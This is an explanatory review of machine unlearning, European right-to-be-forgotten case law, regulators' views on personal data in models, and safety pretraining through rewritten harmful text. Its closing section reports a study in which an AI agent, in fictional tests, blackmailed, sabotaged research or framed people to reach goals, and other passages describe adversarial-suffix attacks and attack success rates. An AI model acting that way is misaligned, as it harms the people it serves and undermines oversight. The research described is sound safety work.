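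Peng and colleagues used six methods to make models forget some of the invented authors in TOFU, then asked about those authors with the correct answer in the prompt. On the smaller of two models, performance fell by between 15.5% and 100%, depending on the method. When asked where an author called Hina Ameen grew up, with the answer, Karachi, in the prompt, the model treated with NPO answered Tokyo and the RMU model produced meaningless letters. By contrast, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could still use dangerous material from a prompt.

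The difference probably arises because a filtered model was never trained on the material, while most unlearning methods penalise it. The penalty also takes effect when the same words appear in a prompt. One of the six methods instead trains the model towards a different answer. This preserved the ability better, but the model forgot less.

To solve this, the researchers add a third term to the objective that penalises the model for answering differently from the original model when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. Average scores with the fact supplied rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on the smaller model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the larger, where 1 is perfect. Forgetting became slightly weaker in some cases. With NPO on the smaller model, for instance, the share of forgotten facts it could still produce unprompted rose from 19% to 25%.

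Whether this counts as a repair depends on the harm. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even exact unlearning is an incomplete safeguard, because a model can learn from its prompt. If a model has lost the concept of a tiger but still knows about cats, stripes and size, a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can then reason about tigers. Removing its knowledge of stripes as well would damage what it knows about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but the tests on filtered models are consistent with their argument. Restoring the ability to use supplied facts is right for old tax rules, but for the pathogen text it reopens a route to misuse, so a developer would still need to filter prompts and answers.

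### Keeping the harmless uses of a concept

Many concepts have both harmful and harmless uses. A bank's security team needs to understand how fraudsters trick staff into revealing passwords, and a model that has forgotten the whole subject can't help them. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a test of whether unlearning can remove the harmful use and keep the harmless one. The test has 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. Each pair has a harmful answer written by an older OpenAI model and a harmless answer on the same concept written by a newer one.

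Kale and Harris trained models on both halves, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. Their main measure, contextual separation, is the average helpfulness of a model's answers to harmless questions minus the average harmfulness of its answers to harmful ones. For comparison, they also trained some models on only the harmless half and others on the harmless half plus refusals of the harmful requests.

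| Version | Separation, Qwen (3 billion parameters) | Separation, Llama (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Best unlearning method (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless answers and refusals | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Trained only on the harmless half | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The best unlearning method reached half the separation of the model trained without the harmful half of the data on Llama, and slightly less than half on Qwen. Part of the gap reflects helpfulness, and the questions closely match the training answers, so a model that remembers those answers has an advantage. The harmfulness scores are more informative. On Llama, harmfulness was 0.08 before any of this training, 0.65 after training on both halves and 0.21 after RMU. RMU reversed most of the increase but left the model more harmful than it was at the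 start.

Refusal training gave better separation than any unlearning method, which counts against the idea that removal is more thorough. But Kale and Harris tested the refusal-trained models on requests much like those the models had learned to refuse, and did not check whether the models still had the knowledge. Refusal training also left the models somewhat less helpful than the unlearning method RMU did.

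RMU did better on larger models, reaching 0.53 on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, though that model also started from a higher score. The concepts a model could separate depended more on the model than on the method. The pairs may also differ in style, since two models wrote them. The test leaves out the most serious subjects, such as bioterrorism, so its results apply more to fraud and disinformation than to the pathogen text.

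### What the person asking is owed

Aslam and colleagues argue that unlearning researchers invoke privacy, safety and copyright without asking what kind of forgetting these goals require. They distinguish never knowing something or forgetting it exactly (exact unlearning), forgetting it imperfectly (approximate unlearning), and knowing it but not acting on it (suppression). They draw on the philosopher Rima Basu, who holds that forgetting can be a moral duty when remembering would unjustly fix someone's identity, as an old juvenile arrest record might. Dorian plausibly expects the accusation to be gone completely, and an approximate method can't guarantee that.

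They add that even a perfect filter might not satisfy him. If a state secretly recorded its citizens' movements, a guarantee that nobody would ever use the records would not address the complaint that the state should not have them.

Their argument about what people may demand rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can reasonably insist that a friend erase an embarrassing evening from memory, because people can't do that. But developers can retrain a model, so people can legitimately demand more of them. Stability AI, for example, could evidently retrain when it wanted to. Aslam and colleagues note that it removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but kept the work of artists who had objected to its use.

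The evaluations support their main claim that methods often don't match aims. They also suggest that the middle category is less stable than it looks. Under harder testing, much of what researchers call imperfect forgetting turns out to be knowledge that the model still has but had stopped stating.

The Stable Diffusion case shows that a company can remove a category of images when it trains a new version, but not that it can retrain every time someone like Dorian sends a request. As a compromise, Liu suggests that developers collect requests and carry them out together at the next scheduled retraining. Dorian would have to wait, perhaps with a filter in place until then. Retraining also would not recall old copies of the model, and Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions of Stable Diffusion remained in circulation.

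Retraining also requires someone to find the data. A request may name a song or a book and leave the developer to locate every quotation and near-copy in trillions of words. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) tested forget sets assembled by searching for such material. The results varied widely between models and methods, and none of them suppressed only the intended work. Dorian's case is easier because his name is unusual and the posts are few. An artist's style is much harder to remove because it also survives in imitations and in other people's descriptions. It is doubtful that a company could remove it, even if it were willing to pay.

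The comparison with state surveillance holds best for a filter, because anyone with access to the model can switch the filter off, much as an official could open the file. The comparison is weaker if a method has changed the parameters so thoroughly that nobody can get the information out. Aslam and colleagues define a machine as knowing something if it has encoded the information in a way that lets it retrieve or act on that information under suitable conditions. By that definition, a model would no longer know the accusation if nobody could ever recover it, whatever the developer called the method, but it is difficult to establish that nobody could.

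Their framework also fits some harms better than others. It starts from people with a claim to be forgotten, such as Dorian or the artists. Nobody has such a claim over the pathogen text. The concern there is whether a user can do more damage with the model than without it. Suppression might be enough for a model on a company's own servers but useless for one that anyone can download and alter.

Aslam and colleagues recommend that developers state which kind of forgetting they are attempting and justify any choice weaker than the strongest. They also want regulators to specify the kind required for each type of data, which is a separate matter from the legal duty to erase. Stating the aim would at least stop a company from describing a filter as deletion. Checking the result is harder because, as Liu explains, two different training sets can produce the same model, so an inspector who sees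 only the parameters may be unable to confirm even exact unlearning. To convince Dorian that the posts are gone, the developer would have to let someone examine the training data and the record of the retraining.

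## The right to be forgotten

Dorian's wish that a model stop repeating an old accusation has a precedent in European law. Since 2014, people in the European Union have been able to make search engines stop showing certain pages in searches for their name. This is commonly called the right to be forgotten, although in its best-known form it does not delete the pages themselves.

### A search for a name

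In early 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices of a property auction to recover social security debts owed by Mario Costeja González. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still produced links to them, although the matter had long been settled. He asked Spain's data protection authority to make the newspaper remove or alter the pages and to make Google drop the links. The authority refused the first request because a ministry had ordered the notices published to attract bidders. It granted the second, and Google challenged the decision in court.

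The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled for Costeja González in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). The court reasoned that searching for a person's name gives anyone a "structured overview" of that person, made up of facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The list of results can therefore intrude on privacy more than the original page does. The court also held that using accurate, lawfully published information can become unlawful once the information is no longer relevant to the purpose of its use. As a rule, the person's rights outweigh the search company's profits and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name. The main exception is for people with a role in public life.

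The ruling did not require the newspaper to take its pages down, and other searches could still lead to them. The case established the right, but it also made Costeja González's debts far better known, because the judgment names him and describes them.

### Delisting, erasure and rectification

Costeja González won delisting, which removes a page from the search results for a person's name but leaves the page online. Erasure, under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), goes further and obliges an organisation to delete the data, for example when it no longer needs them or never had a lawful basis for using them.

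Under the right to rectification in Article 16, people can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a supplementary statement. This is a legal form of keeping content with correction. If a record shows that the police charged someone with theft, adding that a court acquitted them fixes what was misleading about it. A supplementary statement would have done less for Costeja González, because even an accurate note that he had settled his debts would have told every reader about them.

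Under the exceptions in Article 17, an organisation can keep data that it needs for exercising freedom of expression and information. It can also keep data for archiving in the public interest, for historical or scientific research, or for statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. Other exceptions include those for public health and legal claims. A newspaper can therefore often keep a page that a search engine has to delist.

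Courts weighing a request usually consider the person's public role, the time that has passed, the accuracy of the information and the harm it does. Time normally favours the person, but an old fact can gain historical interest. The CJEU ruled in *TU and RE v Google* (2022) that a search engine must delist a page if the person supplies enough evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate. The person doesn't need to win a case against the publisher first.

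How much harm a person must show depends on the remedy they want. Costeja González did not have to prove that the links had harmed him, but someone who wants a newspaper's archive altered has to show serious harm. The serious harm requirement comes from the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights.

### The doctor and the newspaper archive

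The rule comes from *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023). In 1994 the Belgian daily Le Soir printed an article of about twenty lines on a series of fatal road accidents. It named one of the drivers, a doctor the court calls G., who had killed two people in a crash while under the influence of alcohol. G. received a suspended prison sentence in 2000. In 2006 he obtained a rehabilitation order, which ends the legal effects of a conviction and keeps it off the judicial record. In 2008 Le Soir put its archive online for free. The article became the first Google result for G.'s name, and he feared losing his job or his patients because of it.

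The newspaper refused to remove the article, but it wrote to Google three times asking it to delist the article and said it got no reply. G. then sued the publisher, Patrick Hurbain. The Belgian courts ordered Hurbain to replace G.'s name with the letter X in the online version and to pay him one euro.

Hurbain had offered to keep the article intact and add a short text about G.'s rehabilitation. The appeal court in Liège rejected this because the stigma would continue indefinitely and the rehabilitation would become meaningless. It preferred removing part of the record to keeping it all with added context. The article contained no error for a note to correct, and the harm came from its connection with G.'s name.

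Hurbain complained that the order violated his freedom of expression. The Grand Chamber, the human rights court's largest formation, disagreed by twelve votes to five. Its starting point favoured the newspaper, since it held that press archives should generally remain "authentic, reliable and complete". It then weighed seven factors:

- the nature of the information
- the time that had passed
- whether the information was still of interest
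- how well known the person was, and how he had behaved since
- the harm done by keeping the article online
- how easily people could reach it
- the effect of the order on press freedom

The majority agreed with the Belgian courts that G. was unknown to the public, that the accident had no historical importance, and that a free online archive exposed his past to colleagues and patients. The order changed only his name in the online archive, and the print edition still carried it.

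The ruling is weaker support for anonymisation than the vote suggests. The court asked only whether the Belgian judges had weighed the interests properly, and it would have needed "strong reasons" to overrule them. Judge Krenc, who voted with the majority, wrote that he might have decided differently if he had heard the case in the Belgian courts.

Judge Ranzoni, joined by four colleagues, thought the majority had started from the wrong question. In his view, courts should alter a lawful article only as a last resort, after considering every way of making it harder to find, rather than weigh privacy and an archive's integrity as equals. He thought G.'s real complaint was about search results, which delisting could have dealt with without changing the article. He also found no proof of serious harm. He gave little weight to the surviving print edition because many newspapers now publish only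 online. He added that an unknown person may later become prominent, and that publishers who fear lawsuits may leave names out or give in to requests.

The dissent is more convincing on the choice of remedy. The Liège court ruled in September 2014, four months after the CJEU had established a right to delisting, so a less drastic remedy was available. The majority answered that Belgian courts can decide only what the parties ask for, and that Hurbain had opposed using tags to hide the page from search engines. But Ranzoni argued that the court could have refused the order and left G. to pursue delisting. G.'s case is stronger on harm, because a doctor whose patients look him up has an obvious reason to worry, even if he can't name a patient who left.

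Krenc could not see what G.'s name added to an article about road accidents. That is persuasive for this article, but archivists cannot know which names will matter later. Le Soir added a line inviting readers to request the original by email, but its lawyer later told the court that the newspaper had also anonymised its internal master copy. Even this small change was hard to maintain. In late 2021 the named version reappeared in the newspaper's own search engine, and the publisher had to anonymise it again.

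### A fresh start or a tidied record

Supporters of the right argue that one past fact should not define a person forever. When newspapers existed only on paper, anyone looking for reports of G.'s accident had to go to a library and know roughly what to look for. A name search removes that effort and may show the worst day of someone's life first. The human rights court warned that readers can get a "fragmented and distorted picture" from such information, while the person lives in fear of being confronted with it at any time. Society also has an interest in people rebuilding their lives after serving a sentence.

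The main objection is that people with the most to hide can often afford the best lawyers. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the publishers of The Guardian and The Times, told the court in Hurbain's case that altering archives could distort the historical record and make it harder to hold people to account.

Defenders can answer that prominent people are often refused. The same court had earlier upheld decisions rejecting requests from two people convicted of murdering a well-known actor, and from an international businessman whom a newspaper had linked to organised crime. Two Polish lawyers failed to get an article removed even though a court had found that it defamed them. The judges in that case said it was not their role to rewrite history.

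But those are only the requests that somebody contested. Search companies decide most delisting requests themselves, and a small publisher may find it cheaper to agree than to go to court, so the safeguards work best when the publisher has money. Delisting limits the damage because it is reversible. If a person later runs for office, the search engine can restore the link, as long as the newspaper has kept the page.

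### A model has no entry to delist

Google could comply with the 2014 ruling by removing a link from its list of search results. A model has no such list, and the nearest equivalents are as follows.

| Remedy for a published page | What remains | Nearest measure for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting | The page, and other ways of finding it | Filtering answers about the person |
| Anonymising | The article without the name | Replacing the name before training |
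| Adding a statement | The whole record, with a correction | Training on the corrected record, or supplying the correction with the answer |
| Erasure | Any copies held elsewhere | Removing the document and retraining |

A chatbot resembles a search engine in one important respect. When asked about a person, it combines scattered facts into a single profile, which is what concerned the CJEU about name searches. The comparison with an archive is weaker. Nobody needs a model's parameters as an authentic copy of Le Soir, so removing G. from a model would do little harm to the historical record as long as the newspaper kept its own copy. This could change if people came to learn about the past mainly from chatbots because, as Krenc pointed out, an archive's integrity is worth little if people can't get at what it contains.

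If a method forgets a record too thoroughly, the gap may reveal that the record was in the training data, as Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) note in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*. They call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous.

### What European regulators expect

GDPR rights apply only to personal data, so it matters whether a model contains any. In 2024 the Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, the board replied that information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it.

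Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract the data directly, and that the model could reveal them in response to questions, whether or not the user was looking for them. Regulators must judge each model on the evidence, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazabal of the campaign group EDRi told Euronews (2024) that drawing such a fine distinction was "unrealistic". Research on unlearning gives her some support, since how much information testers recover depends on how they ask.

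If a developer broke the law when training a model, regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase the dataset or retrain the model, according to the law firm CMS in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. But the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model if the developer has since made it truly anonymous. That gives developers a strong incentive to claim that they have successfully removed personal data.

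In July 2026 the board published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which was open for consultation until 30 October. The draft covers private companies that train models on data collected from websites. In it, the board concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a model after training.

The GDPR prohibits processing especially sensitive data without a special justification. Such data includes information about a person's health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. In a 2019 case, *GC and Others*, the CJEU held that this prohibition binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means that the search engine has to act when someone makes a request. The EDPB's draft suggests that similar reasoning may cover a model developer who collects sensitive data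 by accident despite serious efforts to avoid it.

Such a developer would have to filter the data before collection, and delete any sensitive data that it later found in the dataset or that a person plausibly identified. It would also have to test whether attackers could extract sensitive data from the model, and block answers that revealed it. In the longer term, the developer should consider unlearning, which the board says may offer an alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion.

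Under the draft, suppressing this kind of sensitive data is acceptable for now, but deletion is the goal. Suppression resembles delisting, since both change what a user receives but leave the underlying material in place. However, a delisted page is still useful to historians and other readers, while information behind a model's filter is of little use to anyone and could still leak.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the board for admitting these limits but objects that its requirements do not always reflect them. The draft may still change, and neither it nor the 2024 opinion has the force of a court judgment. A person who asks a developer to remove something from a model can cite a right in the GDPR, but it is not settled whether the developer must retrain the model or may simply filter its answers.

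### When the chatbot is wrong

Costeja González and G. both objected to accurate information, but many complaints about chatbots concern false information. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

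In 2025 noyb filed a more serious complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record. ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted of murdering two of his sons, alongside correct details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

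The board's documents support the view that data protection law covers such statements. The 2024 opinion covers inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically, and the 2026 draft applies the GDPR's accuracy principle to a model's answers as well as its training data. The remedies are harder to apply. If no web page called Holmen a murderer, there is no document to filter out, and retraining on the same data might produce the same invention or a different one. Supplying accurate information when somebody asks is more promising. This works much like a supplementary statement, except that a wholly false accusation is not worth keeping beside the correction.

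### Forgetting that protects and forgetting that silences

The right to be forgotten begins with a request from the person concerned, but much is left out of a model's training data without one. Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) use "forgetting" for both in *Memory Undone*, a short proposal for a conference talk. They distinguish erasing stored data, unlearning the data's influence on a model, and excluding people or events from a dataset from the start. They argue that forgetting biased or harmful data may protect people, but forgetting perspectives that are already rare may silence them.

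They also say Russian disinformation that is common in training data can distort a model's answers, so removing it could protect readers. But they leave open whether unlearning could repair the damage.

The proposal offers no test for distinguishing the two kinds of forgetting, but the court cases suggest checking who requested the removal, whether it could be contested, and whether the original survives. G. asked for his own name to be removed. Hurbain could contest the order in three Belgian courts and then in Strasbourg, and the print edition survived. A pretraining filter offers much less protection. The women whose mentions disappeared in Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment had not asked for this, and a developer who applies such a filter need not notify the people whose names it removes. The original pages stay online, which limits the loss, but the model learns nothing from them.

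The board's 2026 draft could produce both kinds of forgetting. The board suggests that developers leave out publications that might expose people to abuse or prejudice, and expects them to filter out sensitive data. This protects a man whose sexual orientation someone else revealed on a forum, but the same filter could also remove the testimony of an activist who chose to write about persecution under his own name. The GDPR distinguishes between these cases by making an exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but a classifier that detects only the sensitive detail would remove both pages.

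## Keeping harmful content with an explanation attached

A filter that checks only for sensitive details removes the activist's testimony along with the gossip. To avoid such losses, Maini and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*) had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to include an explanation of the harm. They then trained small models on the rewritten pages and measured how often those models complied with harmful requests.

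### Scoring the pages

The first step gives every page a score from 0 to 5. A page that scores 0 is suitable for everyone, including children. Mild swearing or a casual mention of alcohol earns a 1, and a brief reference to politics or religion can earn a 2. Stereotypes and moderate violence earn a 3. Slurs, conspiracy theories and detailed references to crime earn a 4. A 5 is for hate speech, threats, instructions for harmful acts, and private details published without consent. A page gets the highest score that applies to any part of it.

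An OpenAI model scored a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate its scores. For the full collection, they ran this classifier alongside a larger language model and took the higher of the two scores. The combination caught 95% of the pages that the OpenAI model had scored 1 or higher, while a profanity checker that other developers have used caught 3%. The combination also flagged many harmless pages.

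### Rewrites, refusals and moral lessons

Llama 3.1 8B, a model made by Meta, rewrote the pages that scored from 1 to 3. The researchers instructed it to keep the ideas, explain why anything sensitive was sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context. Early versions of the instructions produced bland summaries that skipped important details. The results improved when the researchers asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud to pupils. In other versions, they asked for podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations between a parent and a child, nearly all aimed at middle-school students. The rewrites came to more than 100 billion tokens.

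The researchers used a model to turn each page that scored 4 or 5 into a conversation in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The model then turned these conversations into short articles on ethics, in the style of an educational website.

Under this scheme, the racist forum thread would score 5, so the model would learn from refusals and moral lessons that such talk is wrong, but would learn little about the thread's coded jokes. The pathogen text contains no slurs or threats, so if it is a dry scientific paper, it might well score 0 and go into training unchanged. The old story about someone's debts could score 5 for disclosing private details. But the instructions for writing refusals require a user request that contains the problematic elements of the original, so the new conversation might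 repeat the person's name and debt.

### Harm tags and steered decoding

Maini and colleagues also inserted harm tags at random positions in the harmful pages, up to 5% of each page's length, but never in safe text. During training, the model learns to predict the tag near harmful wording. This step uses the original pages, so it brings back wording that the rewrites had removed.

The researchers' method uses the tag during decoding, the process of choosing the output text from the model's predictions. It tracks several possible continuations of an answer. At each step, it checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next after each candidate, drops the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most fluent of the rest. For example, if the tag has a probability of 40%, 30%, 5% and 1% after four candidates, the method drops the first two, even if they are the most likely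 as text.

The method always drops half of the candidates, so it discards good continuations of a cake recipe. If every candidate is harmful, it keeps half of them.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had already marked harmful text during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, they used a classifier to rate each sentence of the training text for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then had the trained model generate text following the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Adding the markers only during fine-tuning worked much less well. The models had only 124 million parameters, and the markers gave no reasons. But Korbak and colleagues had already argued that a model should learn from undesirable text while learning not to imitate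 it.

### The results

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. All the models then received instruction training that included examples of refusing harmful requests, after which they complied with almost none of the requests in the tests. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. These problems contain nothing harmful, but this kind of training often makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

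| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewrites of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages that scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and steered decoding | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model more likely to comply than training on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But few developers would filter as heavily as they did. Their scoring rules exclude a page for containing the word "damn" or mentioning an election, and false alarms exclude many more pages. O'Brien and colleagues also had a different aim. They removed a single subject to limit their models' knowledge, whereas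 this test measures whether a model complies. The 43.8% is therefore weak evidence against a filter like O'Brien's.

Adding the rewrites lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points from the level for the safest pages, adding the refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding the moral lessons lowered it by another 5.1. Maini and colleagues write that moral education "brings the largest gain", but its reduction was the smallest of the three. The moral lessons were added last, when the rate was already lower, and a different order might have given different figures.

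The fall from 20.0% to about 8% came from changing both the training and the decoding, so it can't all be attributed to the tags. Adding tags only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, left the rate at about 30%, which suggests that the model needs extended training with them. Steered decoding also protects only people who use it. It runs in the software that generates text from the model, so anyone who downloads the parameters can choose ordinary decoding instead.

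Some of the benefit appeared before any instruction training, when the researchers gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The model with ordinary pretraining completed them 44% of the time, and the one with the full set of materials 11% of the time.

### What the experiment can show

For a model of this size, pretraining on rewrites, refusals and moral lessons gave better protection than pretraining on raw text or on the safest text alone. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

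The rewrites also differ from the original pages in being tidy and written by a larger model that Meta had already trained to be safe. A small model may pick up that model's cautious manner without understanding its reasons. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of text from the same rewriting model, without the explanations. The refusals raise a similar problem because they cover many of the same kinds of harm as the test requests, such as hacking and fraud, so training on them is partly practice for the test.

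The attack success rate is also a poor measure of understanding. Another model judged the answers and was told to count only clear and substantial examples of harm, so a tested model could lower its rate by answering vaguely or changing the subject. A lower rate doesn't establish Maini and colleagues' conclusion that their models became better at understanding why a request is unsafe.

Models with 1.7 billion parameters may be too small to make much use of an explanation. They scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. A larger model might gain more from the explanations, or it might work out the harmful details that the explanations leave vague.

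The researchers found little loss of general ability. Average scores on nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% for four models trained on raw text, on only the safest pages, on those pages plus rewrites, and on that mixture plus refusals and moral lessons. The models were also no more likely to refuse 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects, although the researchers mention a modest effect of this kind in the paper's introduction. But results on TriviaQA, the test that depends most on recalling facts, do not support the claim that rewriting saves facts that filtering would lose. The model trained only on the safest pages scored 34.6%, and adding the rewrites lowered this to 33.0%.

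### The postcard from Duluth

A model turned the three-sentence caption for the postcard of the Duluth lynchings into a conversation between a parent and a child, which shows how much rewriting can change even a short text.

| Detail | Original caption | Printed rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Duluth, Minnesota, 1920 | "Our country", "a long time ago" |
| Victims | Three Black people, two hanging and one on the ground | "Some people" |
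| What they hung from | Not given | Trees |
| Use of the picture | A popular kind of souvenir | A postcard |
| Cause | Not given | Racism and a lack of respect for people who are different |
| Judgement | None | "Very hurtful things" |

The rewrite adds a reason and a judgement, as the researchers wanted. On its own, the caption could be taken for a collector's description of a curiosity. But the rewrite leaves out most of the facts, although the model is instructed to keep all the original ideas in this type of conversation.

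The trees are made up. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Duluth Lynchings*, the mob hanged the men from a light pole. The online gallery Without Sanctuary has a copy of the postcard with a handwritten note on the back that also mentions a pole. The rewriting model had only the caption, and probably added trees because they are part of the most familiar image of a lynching. In the conversation, the child mentions the trees and the parent does not correct the mistake.

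Losing the word "souvenir" is more serious because it was the caption's only sign that people had celebrated the killings. Minnesota Public Radio (2001) describes dozens of men in the photograph leaning in to face the camera, and quotes someone who compares it to a picture of hunters with dead bears. The historical society estimates the crowd at 10,000. The phrase "a lack of understanding" poorly describes people who posed with the bodies and sold the picture.

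Neither version names the victims, Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie. They worked for a travelling circus, and a white couple had accused them and other Black workers of rape. A doctor found no evidence of rape. Courts convicted three white men of rioting and nobody of murder. An explanation that included these facts could be just as short, and it would make the wrong much clearer than saying that some people were hurtful.

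Maini and colleagues print only the beginning of the conversation, so later lines may restore some of what is missing. A model also learns about Duluth from many pages, so one caption might matter little if the other pages kept their original wording. But a detailed history of a lynching describes violence and racism, so the classifier would probably flag it too, and the model that rewrote the caption would rewrite the history for schoolchildren.

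### Who writes the correction

The historical society's article has a named author, Tina Burnside, as well as a list of sources and the date of its last revision, so a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to tell. The rewrite of the postcard has no named author, sources or revision date. A model wrote it following researchers' instructions, along with so many other rewrites that people can check only a small sample.

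The choice of model also matters. When the researchers were looking for a model to score pages, they tried Llama 3.1 8B on an article about a student who had built robotic sunglasses. The article jokingly described the sun as a massive ball sending out radiation, and the model scored it 4 for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure. The researchers used a different model for scoring, but they used Llama 3.1 8B to write the corrections. Rewriting and scoring are different skills, but a model that misses an obvious joke may also misjudge what needs an explanation.

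Some of the decisions are political. The scoring instructions include a sample sentence that calls for overthrowing the government because it is corrupt. Its recommended score is 4 because it promotes extremism and an illegal act. A page like that becomes a refusal followed by a moral lesson. This may be reasonable for a call to arms in a democracy, but the same rule would apply to a dissident's leaflet against a dictatorship. A filter would also remove the leaflet, but it would not replace it with a lesson against it.

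Developers could reduce these problems without giving up on rewriting. They could require each rewrite to keep every name, date, place and number, apart from private details, and check this with software. For well-documented events, they could supply the rewriting model with an account by historians, so it would not have to guess. They could also publish the originals beside the rewrites so that others could compare them. These steps would not settle whose moral judgement the explanation should express, but they would at least let others see which judgement it does express.

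### When to introduce the explanations

Maini and colleagues used their materials from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, asked whether starting later would work better. They had all worked on the earlier paper, and they used the same data and model size. One model received the rewrites and refusals from the beginning. Two others trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before receiving them, and a fourth trained on safe text throughout. The researchers ran the experiment with and without harm tags.

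Under ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% produced the safest base models, and training on safe text throughout produced the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% did best. These results support the earlier finding that training on safe text alone prepares a model poorly for harmful requests, though both come from the same group and rely on the same definition of safe text.

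Steered decoding generally worked better with an early start, because it depends on a close link between the tag and harmful text, and a model that sees the tag from the beginning has more time to learn that link. Consistent with this, probes separated safe pages from harmful ones most accurately in models that had seen tags from the start. But when the researchers attacked the models by adding optimised strings of characters to harmful requests, steered decoding worked much better in the models that had first seen tags at the 20% or 60% point.

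Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn ordinary language and facts before it can make good use of explanations, and they compare this to teaching children arithmetic before wars and tragedies. Their experiment doesn't test that idea directly, because a model that starts later also sees fewer rewrites and refusals. They note that more of this material did not consistently make models safer, which they take as a sign that timing itself matters. But there could also be a best amount, beyond which more refusals and lessons do harm. To separate the effects of timing and amount, they would have to give every model the same amount of material at different times.

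The experiment also offers some support for the claim that rewriting preserves facts. On TriviaQA, the model that had rewrites from the start scored 12.7%, and the model that never had them scored 6.0%. The earlier paper found a small difference in the opposite direction, but its scores were all much higher, so the two teams probably ran the test differently. It is still unclear whether rewriting preserves facts.

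### Giving reasons and giving examples

Developers can also teach a model reasons after pretraining. Reflection AI filtered the pretraining data for its Beam model, then trained a separate version on the principles it should follow and merged that version's behaviour into the final model. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether reasons add anything to good examples. It mainly uses Claude Sonnet 4, which is far larger and more capable than the models in the pretraining experiments.

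The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving to achieve a goal. In fictional tests, Claude works as an agent and can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resists the temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

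They then instructed the model to think carefully about ethics, openness and human oversight, and generated new answers to the same kind of scenario. They removed this instruction before training on the answers. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it spent more time explaining its values. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when each set had exactly 8,000 examples, so the quantity of data is unlikely to explain the difference. Maini and colleagues could not rule out that explanation in their experiment.

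In another set of examples, much less like the test, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. One user, responsible for the security of a power grid, asks whether to let automatic defences act without human approval. Training on about 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Training on cases like the test can therefore improve the test score while leaving the wider problem in place, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes the problem harder to detect.

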